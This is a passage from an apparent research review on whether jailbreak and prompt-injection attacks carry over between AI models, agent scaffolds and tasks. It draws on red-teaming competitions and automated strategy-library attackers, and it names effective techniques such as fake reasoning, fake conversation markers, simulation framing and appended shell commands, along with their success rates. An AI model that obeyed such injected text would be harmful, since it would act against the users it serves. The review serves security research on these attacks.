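This is a problem for anyone who draws general conclusions from a single model. When Chang, Kuo and colleagues compared two data recipes using one model from each, they misidentified the more vulnerable recipe 23.4% of the time. Choosing test prompts on several models should help. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues build a safety benchmark this way, using a small set of development models to select prompts from a larger pool.

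### How far the results apply

All the models in the main experiment have one billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models. In smaller models trained on one of the recipes, the gap between same-run and different-run correlations was 0.204 with 150 million parameters and 0.211 with 300 million, similar to the 0.171 with one billion. This range of sizes is too narrow to predict the gap in much larger models. The tighter relationship that Angell and colleagues found among large models hints that those may be more alike in their weaknesses, but it is based on very few pairs.

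The models also shared their safety data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with different safety data and got almost the same gap, 0.178 compared with 0.175, so it's unlikely that one dataset produced the result. However, the repeat experiment didn't measure how much two models would differ if each had its own safety training, as models from different companies do. All 150 models also have the same basic design, so the correlation of 0.779 between models with different data may be higher than it would be between models from different companies.

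The study counts any response that isn't a refusal as a failure, but the persona experiments showed that a model can stop refusing without giving a harmful answer. The study's judge also missed many refusals. The average failure rate was 52.8% using the judge's labels, but 27.8% after a check against human labels. When two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models, they still found more agreement within a run than between runs, but the gap was 0.156 instead of the judge's 0.203, with a wide margin of error.

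Both studies used fixed sets of prompts. An adaptive attacker could instead look for each model's weaknesses, so differences between models may only increase the number of tries an attack takes.

### Learning which attacks to prefer

An attacker may do nearly as well with a model's second- or third-best template as with its best, so one template doesn't need to be the best on every model. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker with no expertise could learn which known jailbreaks to prefer on one model and apply those preferences to another.

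The experiment used 70 jailbreaks and 15 open models. A bandit algorithm chose one jailbreak for each request, balancing new jailbreaks against those that had already worked. Each time a jailbreak worked, the algorithm became more likely to choose it again. The resulting probabilities, one for each jailbreak, carried over to the next model.

| Model used for learning | Target model | Attack success rate |
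|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 89% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Grok | 21% |

Preferences learned on Llama 3.3 70B worked almost as well on Gemma 3 27B as those learned on Gemma itself, even though the models come from different companies. Preferences also carried over between subjects. When the algorithm learned from requests in five areas, such as finance and healthcare, and then attacked a sixth, its average success changed by at most about six percentage points.

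The high success rates partly reflect easy requests and weak models. With no jailbreak, the 15 models complied with about 44% of the requests on average, and one jailbreak used every time raised this to 73%. When Shukla and colleagues limited the algorithms to the ten weakest jailbreaks, several algorithms still succeeded about half the time, which is hardly better than asking directly. The judge was Gemma 3 27B, which was also the target in most of the rows above. It judged about 95% of a set of labeled responses correctly, but it could still be biased when judging its own.

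The result for Grok is hard to interpret without knowing how often it would have answered the plain requests. Shukla and colleagues also found that attack success on such commercial services varied with the settings and the time of day.

These findings are compatible with the unstable rankings in the experiment by Chang, Kuo and colleagues, where the most effective prompts also kept most of their success on a model from another run. An attacker who picks from several good jailbreaks loses little when those jailbreaks change rank.

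This approach is less likely to work on a model with unusual weaknesses. OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, were vulnerable to different jailbreaks than the other models were. The jailbreak that worked best on average succeeded only 6% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, while an algorithm that learned on that model reached 49%. An attacker who had learned only from the other models would probably have favored the wrong jailbreaks.

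## Do attacks on AI agents carry over between models and tasks?

Most of the experiments with chat models replayed fixed prompts. In two public competitions, people attacked AI agents and could revise each attack after seeing how the agent responded. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran both with support from government AI institutes and several AI developers. The organizers later reran thousands of the successful attacks on other models, so the competitions also provide a large test of whether attacks carry over unchanged.

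### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first competition, held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 participants tried about 1.8 million times to get agents to break their rules and succeeded more than 60,000 times. The 44 scenarios included a medical clerk that had to keep patients' records private and a sales agent that was not allowed to charge more than $35 for a vial of insulin. Participants got all 22 models to break their rules in every scenario. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%.

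The organizers selected up to five successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 4,700 in total, and reran them on 19 models. Attacks that had broken robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same company had similar weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the results, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer to other models.

The reruns may have made some attacks look more transferable than they were. When an attack took several turns, the organizers kept the source model's earlier replies in the conversation, so the target model continued from a point the attacker had reached with another model. The target might have resisted the same messages if it had answered all of them itself.

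The organizers also looked for attacks that worked in several scenarios with only small changes. They linked successful single-turn attacks on different scenarios if their texts had a similarity score above 0.9. Most attacks were specific to one model and scenario, but some groups of near-copies succeeded across many models and scenarios.

One of these attacks was a template with a slot for the harmful task. It worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. So fixed text can carry over to many tasks on the same model. None of these five models was from the Claude family, which was the most robust in the competition.

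### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The second competition, described by Dziemian and colleagues, covered only indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, about one in 31. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and also gave the user a final answer with no sign that anything was wrong, while in seven others the harmful action was enough.

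Attackers had some advantages that they would usually lack in practice. They could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organizers also asked for the companies' separate safety filters to be turned off, and disabled extended reasoning in ten of the 13 models. But each attack was a single piece of text, and the attacker couldn't follow up after the agent responded. The success rates are therefore useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often attacks succeed on real products.

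Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, but Opus 4.5 in only 13. Attacks succeeded most often against tool-using agents (4.8%), followed by computer-operating agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Each participant saw the models under random names, so a model's reputation couldn't easily influence who attacked it.

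### Rerunning the successful attacks

Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, which gave them 2,679. They ran each attack once on all 13 models and on two others, leaving out the computer-operating scenarios for models that can't read images. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally broken:

| Attacks that had broken | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
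|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% (same model) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | At least 12% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks on the most robust model also worked on many others, while attacks on a weak model worked mainly on other weak models. Allowing for rounding, at most one of the 276 attacks from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. At least 95 of the 276 failed on every closed model.

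The researchers suggest that attacks on robust models exploit basic weaknesses in how language models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models often rely on simpler tricks. CAISI, a US government center for testing AI, also reports the one-way pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, but it helped design the analysis, so its report isn't independent confirmation.

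Transfer could be just as lopsided, though, if all the attacks exploited the same kind of weakness. Suppose each attack has a strength, each model has a resistance, and an attack works when its strength is greater than the model's resistance. An attack that beats the most resistant model will then beat all the others, while most attacks that beat the least resistant model will beat few others.

Real attacks don't follow this simple model exactly. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 failed on weaker models between 19% and 56% of the time. But many attacks failed even when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally broken. The rerun success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models. If it was close to 50% for Opus 4.5, its attacks worked about as well on the other models as on Opus 4.5 itself, but if it was close to 100%, they worked only 44% to 81% as often on the other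 models.

These reruns also imply that a small number of attack texts were far stronger than the rest. Only 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but rerunning the successful ones produced a success rate of at least 50%. If all the attempts had been equally likely to work, the rerun rate would have been about 0.5% again.

Attacks on Opus 4.5 may not transfer quite as well as the table suggests, for three reasons. First, there were only 44 of them. With so few attacks, a measured rate of 44% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 59%, and the uncertainty is greater if one participant wrote several similar attacks.

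Second, participants could reuse an attack that had worked on one model against another. The organizers removed duplicates only within the same pairing of model and scenario, so the same text could count as an attack from two different models. Someone who had broken Gemini might well have tried the same text on Opus 4.5. If it worked, it would also count as an Opus 4.5 attack, but its success on Gemini in the rerun would be weak evidence that attacks developed on Opus 4.5 transfer.

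Third, participants broke Opus 4.5 in only a minority of scenarios, and these may have been easy scenarios for attacks on any model. Suppose successful attacks also work on a third model 70% of the time in an easy scenario and 30% of the time in a hard one. If participants broke Opus 4.5 only in the easy scenario but broke Qwen3 VL equally often in both, the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 will transfer 70% of the time and those that broke Qwen3 VL 50% of the time, even though the two sets are equally good within each scenario. Comparing only scenarios in which participants had broken both source models would remove this problem.

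The finding that Qwen3 VL's attacks rarely, if ever, worked on Opus 4.5 is more reliable, because copying would have made them more likely to work. Many of these attacks came from scenarios in which nobody broke Opus 4.5. But if the attacks were spread evenly across scenarios, around 90 came from ones in which somebody did, and at most one success in 90 is still a very low rate.

Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, wrote that an attacker who breaks the most robust model can probably break everything. That claim is too strong for any single attack. One model resisted 56% of the attacks from Opus 4.5, so no more than 44% of them can have worked on every model. An attacker with all of that 44% would have a better chance than one with a single attack, at least in the scenarios the attacks came from.

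The average success rate across all 2,679 attacks depends on which models the attacks came from. The seven models outside the Claude, GPT and Grok families supplied 70% of them, because participants broke those models more often. The full set worked on 53% of tries on Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. About 67 attacks worked on Opus 4.5, and at least 22 of those had already broken it. This leaves at most about 45 successes among the 2,635 attacks from other models, or 1.7%. Opus 4.5 would look much less robust in a test with more attacks from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

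### Old attacks on newer models

A model's successor may resist attacks that worked on the original. Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, was vulnerable to 16% of the rerun attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Attacks from outside competitions have done even worse on recent models. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined instructions that people had hidden in text on the code-sharing site GitHub to try to make coding agents obey them. When the researchers replayed 43 of these attacks offline, all failed on Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 and on GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest model in the test, complied with eight (19%), one of them only partly. Small models suit agents that run automatically on every new bug report, so old attack text could still work on agents that attackers can easily reach.

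Newer models also differ greatly in how well they resist injections. According to results quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time on Claude Opus 5, 20.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% on GPT-5.6 Luna. An attacker who practices on a weak model could therefore easily collect texts that don't work on a strong one.

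### What the 27 strategies add

The reruns tested exact text. To study the strategies behind it, Dziemian and colleagues had a language model describe up to eight strategies in each attack that participants had submitted for judging. This produced more than 150,000 descriptions, which a program grouped by similarity into nearly 1,000 clusters. The same model read ten examples from each cluster and gave the cluster a name. A second model condensed the clusters into a short list, which the researchers edited by hand into a final set of 27 strategies. They then labeled every attempt with the strategies it used.

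Most strategies succeeded at similar rates, with 24 of the 27 between 3.0% and 4.3%. Faking the agent's own reasoning succeeded most often, at 4.3%, and emotional manipulation least often, at 1.6%. Presenting the task as a simulation or fiction succeeded 3.7% of the time, impersonating an authority or the user 3.4%, and giving the agent a new persona 3.3%. Task decomposition isn't among the 27, probably because each attacker controlled only one piece of text.

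The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy, with a 17-fold difference between the most and least vulnerable models. However, the strategies may differ more than they appear to, because each attempt used four of them on average. Impersonation, for example, appears in 41% of attempts, so its success rate is unlikely to be far from the overall average of 3.2%. Participants also chose where to use each strategy, so a strategy tried mostly on vulnerable models would look more effective than it was.

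In the reruns, three strategies had transfer rates of around 30%: writing out the tool call the attacker wants, adding fake markers that seem to end one part of the conversation and begin another, and inventing messages between the user and the agent. Fake reasoning had a rate of 27%. The reruns used the finished attack texts unchanged, so these rates don't measure how often a strategy works when someone rewrites the text for a new target.

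The reruns suggest that exact wording matters a great deal. Only 4.3% of all attempts with fake reasoning succeeded, but texts with fake reasoning that had already worked once succeeded in 27% of reruns. An attacker with a single try would therefore do better to copy a text that has already worked than to write an average new one from the same idea.

This comparison favors the strings, because the 27% covers only texts that had already succeeded, including reruns on the models they had originally worked on, while the 4.3% includes beginners' attempts and rough drafts. A skilled attacker who revised the text for each target might do much better than either figure. Still, knowing the strategy was not enough for most attempts to succeed.

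The three strategies with the highest transfer rates all imitate the format in which a model receives its conversation, and these formats differ between models. *ChatInject* (2025) tested attacks that wrap an instruction in a different model's format. These attacks generally worked better when that format was similar to the target's own. Faking a format may thus apply to many models, but the attacker may need to change the details for each one. The other strategies may depend less on such details, although the competition didn't test this.

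*Your AI, My Shell* (2025) tested attacks hidden in rule files for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The attacks presented a malicious command as a required step and gave a reason for it. Moving this text or slightly rephrasing it left at least 17 of 20 attacks working. Removing parts of this framing left none working in one version and one in another. The attacks therefore depended more on the framing, which is close to what this report calls a strategy, than on its exact wording. Changing the user's request had little effect, with 15 to 19 of 20 attacks working in each version.

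Wei and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three web pages that looked the same and carried the same kind of attack. The agent checked the claim against other sources and caught the attack when it was worded as an instruction, but accepted a false claim when it was worded as a fact. Three pages are too few to establish a general rule, though a small grammatical change can apparently decide whether a model treats text as suspicious.

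### Strategies across settings and model families

In the 2026 competition, the best strategies differed more between types of agent than between model families. Attaching a harmful shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system) to a harmless one was the only strategy in the top three for more than one type of agent. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers want different things from different agents. A hidden command is useful if an agent can run commands, but not if the attacker wants the agent to click a button on a web page.

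Fake reasoning, by contrast, was among the three best strategies for the Claude models, the GPT models and the open models. Fake markers were also near the top for Claude and GPT. This suggests that an attacker who changes models can keep more of their preferred strategies than one who changes tasks. The evidence is modest because the leading strategies were so close that a few successful participants could have changed the order.

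### One template in 21 scenarios

Some texts did carry over to many tasks with little change. The simulation attacks mentioned earlier were the largest of five groups of near-copies that Dziemian and colleagues found, each covering at least three scenarios:

| What the attacks did | Scenarios | Models | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel | 21 | 9 | 63 |
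| Claimed that a formal document replaced the usual rules | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| Used lines and symbols to make new rules look important | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Assigned the agent an "alignment mode" that changed how it read its rules | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Began with harmless content, then added commands | 3 | 9 | 19 |

The first group is the competition's best evidence that something close to a string can be broadly useful. The same simulation text succeeded in 21 scenarios, which shouldn't have happened if attacks worked only with the details of one task.

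But it didn't work in every combination of those scenarios and models. There are 189 combinations (21 scenarios × 9 models), and the group contains 63 successful attacks. Each attack succeeded on one model in one scenario, so together they cover at most 63 combinations, or a third. They could cover as few as 21, if each scenario had successes on only one model and all nine models appeared at least once.

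| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | Success | ? | ? |
| Scenario 2 | ? | Success | ? |
| Scenario 3 | ? | ? | Success |

In this made-up example, an attack has worked in three scenarios and on three models, but in only three of the nine combinations. The question marks could be failures or combinations that nobody tried, so the number of scenarios and models a template has broken isn't enough to calculate its success rate. The results for the 2025 template are more informative because the organizers reported the share of scenarios in which it worked on each of five models.

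Each of the first four groups came from a single participant, and the last came from nine. The 50 most active participants made about 88% of all attempts. They may have found unusually good templates, or they may just have tried theirs on more models and scenarios. A text that someone tries on every model and scenario has many more chances to look universal than one whose author moves on after a single success.

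The five groups contain only 117 attacks in total, a small fraction of the competition's successes. Most successful texts weren't near-copies of a text that worked widely. But the search could find only texts that someone had reused. A text that would have worked in 20 scenarios wouldn't have appeared in any group if its author tried it in only one.

The groups and the 27 strategies therefore don't show whether strings or strategies carry over better between tasks. The simulation template succeeded in more than half of the scenarios, which is a lot for nearly fixed text. The simulation strategy as a whole succeeded in 3.7% of attempts, but this can't be compared with the template's record, which leaves out failed attempts.

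### Changing only the scaffold

A few other experiments held the model fixed and changed the software around it, which neither competition did. Most found that the same attacks worked at quite different rates.

The largest is in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tested agents in simulated versions of services such as Gmail and PayPal. An automated attacker first developed attacks that worked on a substitute agent, such as GPT-5.1 in a scaffold called the OpenAI Agents SDK. The researchers then tried the same attacks, without changes, on other combinations of model and scaffold. GPT-5.2 appeared in two scaffolds:

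| Attacks on GPT-5.2 | OpenAI Agents SDK | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| All direct attacks | 58.8% | 38.6% |
| All indirect attacks | 46.7% | 35.6% |
| Indirect, office workflows | 63.1% | 26.1% |
| Indirect, coding | 79.3% | 65.3% |
| Indirect, legal work | 66.2% | 65.0% |
| Indirect, web browsing | 24.8% | 27.6% |

The direct attacks were 66% as successful in OpenClaw as in the SDK, and the indirect ones were 76% as successful. The test used nearly 1,900 direct and 2,000 indirect attacks, so chance can't explain the overall gaps. The change of scaffold cut success by more than half in office workflows but hardly affected it in legal work.

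OpenClaw may protect GPT-5.2 better than the SDK does, or the attacks may suit the SDK because the attacker developed at least some of them there. To tell which, researchers would have to develop a second set of attacks in OpenClaw and try it in the SDK. If each set worked best in the scaffold where it was developed, the attacks would be tailored to their scaffolds, but if both sets worked better in the SDK, the SDK would offer weaker protection.

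In this case, upgrading the model affected attack success more than changing the scaffold did. Within OpenClaw, indirect attacks succeeded 35.6% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 17.7% on GPT-5.5.

A scaffold can also change which model looks safer. *Your AI, My Shell* tested the same 314 malicious instructions in Cursor and in GitHub Copilot, another coding tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed more of them than Claude 4 Sonnet in Cursor (76.8% versus 69.1%) but fewer in Copilot (41.1% versus 52.2%). The researchers ran each test only once, on 2025 versions of both tools, but the differences are large for a sample of 314 attacks.

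Bagmar and Saraf offer an explanation for such reversals. They tested poisoned setup instructions on the same model in two harnesses, Claude Code and Copilot CLI. Claude Code pauses before running a command, which lets the model inspect a suspicious package. Copilot CLI runs commands immediately, but its built-in instructions include a security warning. The pause seemed to help when the package came from an address on the local machine, and the warning seemed to help when it came from an unfamiliar website.

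But most of their attacks had the same result in both harnesses. Switching harnesses changed whether the model usually caught the attack for two of the 13 attack types with Claude Opus 4.8 and three with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In both harnesses, both models installed software with known security flaws in every run and always refused to install a package suggested by an error message. An attack can therefore work equally well in two harnesses if neither has a safeguard against it.

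Changing a model's scaffold can change how often attacks succeed without changing which user request leaves the agent most vulnerable. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) hid attacks in code repositories and tested four combinations of coding agent and model, including GPT-5.4 in both Codex and OpenCode. Attacks on GPT-5.4 were more successful in Codex, but in all four combinations attacks worked best when the user had asked the agent to run tests.

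Wei and colleagues found less stability. In OpenClaw, all five models they tested were most vulnerable to attacks in skill files, then email, then web pages. In a scaffold called Nanobot, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was most vulnerable to attacks in email, then skill files, then web pages, but this difference could be due to chance because each channel had only 40 test cases.

An attack can also depend on a quirk of one scaffold and how a model responds to it. *QueryIPI* (2025) placed attacks in the descriptions of tools that coding agents use. They worked 95% of the time on GPT-5 in the Cline agent, but averaged 26% over all the combinations of agent and model. One attack, designed for a simulated version of Copilot, exploited the way the agent joined all the tool descriptions into one line. It stopped working when the researchers changed the model, because the new models interpreted that line differently.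 Changing the scaffold could also have broken it.

Scaffolds can affect safety even without an attacker. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ran ordinary safety tests on six models. The models responded safely 75.9% of the time when queried directly, about 75% of the time in two scaffolds, and 68.6% of the time in a third, which splits a task into pieces and combines the results. This is another reason to test each scaffold without an attack as well as with one.

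All of these scaffold experiments reused the same text or the same small set of attacks. None compared stored strings with strategies that an attacker could reword for the new scaffold. There is good evidence that unchanged text can lose much of its success when the scaffold changes, but few experiments have tested whether an attacker who knows the strategy could recover that success by rewriting the text.

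## Do libraries of learned strategies work on models they were not built on?

Some automated attackers keep a strategy library, a collection of strategy descriptions that a language model uses to write new text for each target. If strategies transfer, a library built on one set of models should also help against others.

Library entries usually contain more than a strategy, though. Many combine a description of the strategy with an example of text that worked, and some include a template. The attacker can therefore reuse wording as well as ideas, so these systems are an imperfect test of whether strategies transfer on their own.

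### How an attacker builds its own library

Persuasion attacks such as PAP use strategies listed by people, whereas *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) finds its own automatically. One model writes a jailbreak, the target replies, and another model scores how harmful the reply is. When one attempt scores higher than another, a separate model compares the two prompts and describes the difference as a strategy. Each library entry has the strategy's name, a short definition and the better prompt as an example.

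The program files each strategy under the reply the target gave before the improvement. When a later target gives a similar reply, the program looks up the strategies that raised the score most after such replies. A flat refusal and an off-topic answer can therefore lead to different strategies.

Liu and colleagues ran the program on Llama 2 7B, which produced 21 strategies, and then tested this fixed library on six other models. With Llama 2 7B also writing the attacks, success was 27.5% on Llama 2 7B itself and between 31.8% and 48.0% on the others. Letting the library keep growing on the new targets added less than five percentage points in every test. Changing the model that wrote the attacks could matter more. With the same 21 strategies, success on Llama 3 8B rose from 39.2% to 57.0% when Llama 3 70B replaced Llama 2 7B as the attacker.

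These results don't show how much the library helped. The attacker had up to 150 rounds per request, and the transfer test had no version without a library. The other targets may just have been easier to break.

When tries are limited, AutoDAN-Turbo can do worse than an attack that has no library. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) limited several attacks to ten calls to the target per request and averaged the results over eight newer models. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 33.6% of the time on one set of requests and 29.6% on another, compared with 70.9% and 54.6% for TAP, which starts afresh on every request. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, which allowed far more rounds, AutoDAN-Turbo beat TAP by 57.7% to 26.0%. The models and the implementation also differed, so the call limit may not fully explain the reversal. If a library helps only after many rounds, it would be much less useful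 against a service that bans suspicious users.

### A borrowed library against an empty one

In *Genesis*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) included a better control, in which the attacker started with an empty library. The attacker hides instructions in the code of web pages to make a browsing agent enter the wrong information, such as the name of a different stock. The researchers built libraries on 240 tasks and tested them on 600 others, with up to ten tries per task.

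| Target model | Empty library at the start | Library built on the same model | Libraries built on the other two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 53.0% | 54.7% and 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.1% | 44.9% | 41.7% and 38.2% |
| GPT-5 | 19.3% | 24.0% | 21.5% and 20.8% |

Libraries built on other models added about ten points on GPT-4o, slightly more than GPT-4o's own library did. They added 5.6 and 2.1 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only 2.2 and 1.5 on GPT-5, where the gains could be noise even with 600 tasks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, a borrowed library gave between a quarter and two thirds of the benefit of the model's own.

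The attacker and the target always ran on the same model, so changing the model changed both. GPT-5 may have written a better library than GPT-4o could, which would explain why GPT-4o did best with strategies from another model's library.

The attacker also added strategies to the initially empty library as it worked through the 600 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues removed the library, the attack succeeded on GPT-4o only 29.9% of the time. Learning during the test raised this to 44.5%, and starting with a library built on GPT-4o raised it to 53.0%. Most of the benefit therefore came from strategies that the attacker could learn while attacking the target.

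### PIMiner on unseen models

*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested a library on a wider range of models. Its system, PIMiner, writes indirect injections. For each test case, one model picks the three most relevant library entries, and a second model uses them to write an injection, with up to ten tries. The second model is also given the results of its earlier tries on the same case and notes on what has worked against the current target in other cases. After each round of training, another model updates the library by adding new strategies and recording where not to use old ones that keep failing.

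PIMiner built its library by attacking GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It used 20 cases from each of two benchmarks: IPIArena, which consists of the 41 scenarios from the human competition, and AgentDojo, which covers office work, banking, travel and Slack messages. Wang and colleagues then tested it on 21 other cases from IPIArena and 30 from AgentDojo. These are some of its success rates within ten tries:

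| Target model | Used to build the library? | IPIArena (21 cases) | AgentDojo (30 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | No | 81.0% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 42.9% | 40.0% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, another unseen model, was the most vulnerable on AgentDojo, at 93.3%. The Gemini and DeepSeek results are the best evidence that the system works on unfamiliar models, because the library contained no experience with either company's models. GPT-5.1 is a less demanding test because it is a later version of GPT-5.

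Claude Opus 4.5 belongs to the same family as two of the training models, yet PIMiner broke it in only two of 51 cases. Strategies learned on related models evidently help little if the target model is much better defended.

With so few cases, the rates are imprecise. The 4.8% for Opus 4.5 is one success in 21, which is compatible with a true rate from well under 1% to about 24%. The 61.9% for GPT-5.1 is 13 successes in 21, which is compatible with a true rate from about 38% to 82%. PIMiner's higher success on GPT-5.1 than on Sonnet 4.5 could be due to chance.

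New cases from the same two benchmarks also have much in common with the old ones. Another test used InjecAgent, a benchmark that played no part in building the library. PIMiner succeeded in all 30 cases on both GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, neither of which it had attacked in training. A plain injected instruction worked only 1% to 2% of the time on these models. These results show that PIMiner can handle new tasks and new models together, although both models are small and relatively weak.

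### The library's own share

None of these results shows what would have happened without the library, so Wang and colleagues removed parts of PIMiner and measured the average success rate on IPIArena across four unseen models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.1. They left out Opus 4.5 because its success rates were too low to compare versions of the system.

With Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the attacks, the full system beat an attacker that remembered only its tries on the current case by 19.8 percentage points. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was 17.8 points. But these gains come from both the library and the notes on the current target. The notes come from attacking the new model, so their contribution is not transfer.

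A hypothetical example shows how to separate the library's effect from that of the notes. Suppose the basic attacker succeeds 40% of the time, 50% with the library alone, 52% with the notes alone, and 60% with both. The library then adds ten percentage points for an attacker without notes and eight for one with them. Both gains are smaller than the 20 points that the library and notes add together.

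In the real experiment, the library and the notes each helped on their own, and removing either from the full system reduced success. The library's share of the combined gain was therefore positive but smaller than the full 19.8 points with Haiku and 17.8 with Sonnet. With 21 cases and four targets, the combined gains amount to only about 15 extra successes, so even an exact split between the library and the notes would be uncertain.

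Adding strategies to the attacker's instructions didn't always help. When the attacker received the whole library instead of the three most relevant entries, success rose by 1.2 points with Haiku but fell by 7.5 with Sonnet.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the library's effect. Wang and colleagues gave three library entries per case to PAIR, which keeps no notes from other cases. They tested six models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek as attackers against GPT-4o mini. The library helped across this range of attackers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, success within ten tries rose from three of the 21 cases (14%) to 11 (52%).

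This is good evidence that one model can use another's library and that the library can make a large difference. But GPT-4o mini was the easiest target on IPIArena, so the gain could be much smaller on a stronger model.

It is also unclear where the library's useful advice came from. Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model than Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacked the training models and wrote the library. Some of its advice about prompt injection may come from Opus's own training rather than from those attacks. Researchers could test this by having Opus write a second library without attacking any models first, then comparing the two libraries.

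The library's entries suggest that some strategies suit only certain models. Impersonating someone the agent already trusts worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but according to the library, simpler claims were usually enough on the other three training models. Another strategy avoids any claim of authority, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had treated several such claims as signs of manipulation. Part of the library's value may therefore be its records of when a strategy works, but an attacker facing an unfamiliar model has to guess which records apply.

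### Moving single strategies between models

PIMiner can switch strategies after a failure, so its success rates don't show how well any one strategy transfers. Wen and colleagues tested strategies individually. Their system stores each strategy as a "skill", a file with instructions for rewriting a request and advice on when to use them. It starts with 16 skills based on published jailbreaks. After a series of failed attacks, a model looks for common reasons and writes new skills, or combines or improves old ones.

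Even the original skills varied greatly in how well they worked on different targets, and none was best on every model. One that disguises requests as code had the highest average success rate, 42.1% with a single try, but never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of the two benchmarks.

To test transfer, the researchers chose seven new skills that had recovered the most failures on the models where the system developed them. They used each skill to write one prompt per request, using only requests that hadn't been used to develop that skill. They then sent the same prompt to the skill's source model and to two models the system hadn't attacked when developing new skills, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2.

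| Model on which the skill was developed | Success on that model | Success on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Success on GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.5% | 77.2% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 60.7% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.6% | 33.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 55.6% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.3% | 30.4% | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
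| Average | 36.2% | 40.6% | 25.6% |

The prompts were new to the source models too, so skills picked for lucky successes don't inflate those models' success rates and make transfer look worse than it is. The average transfer ratio was 0.71 for GLM and 1.12 for DeepSeek, which is probably easier to break than the source models. When the system tried the original skills in random order on one benchmark, it succeeded within ten tries 94.1% of the time on DeepSeek and 10.2% of the time on GPT-5.4.

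Individual skills varied widely around these averages. Two skills from GPT-5.4 worked better on both new models than on GPT-5.4 itself, while another worked 44.4% of the time on GPT-5.4 and never on GLM. A single borrowed skill may therefore work well or not at all, so an attacker has good reason to carry several.

Wen and colleagues didn't rewrite the prompts for each target, so an adaptive attacker might have done better. Their scoring was also strict, since only replies with the highest of five scores counted as successes. The last skill in the table succeeded 3.0% of the time on GLM, but 57 of the 67 replies received the second- or third-highest score, and the replies scored as fairly harmful on a separate measure. This skill would have appeared to transfer well under more lenient scoring.

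### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker model can also learn through reinforcement learning. It produces many attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds that earned a reward. What it learns is stored in its weights, so nobody can read it as a list of strategies.

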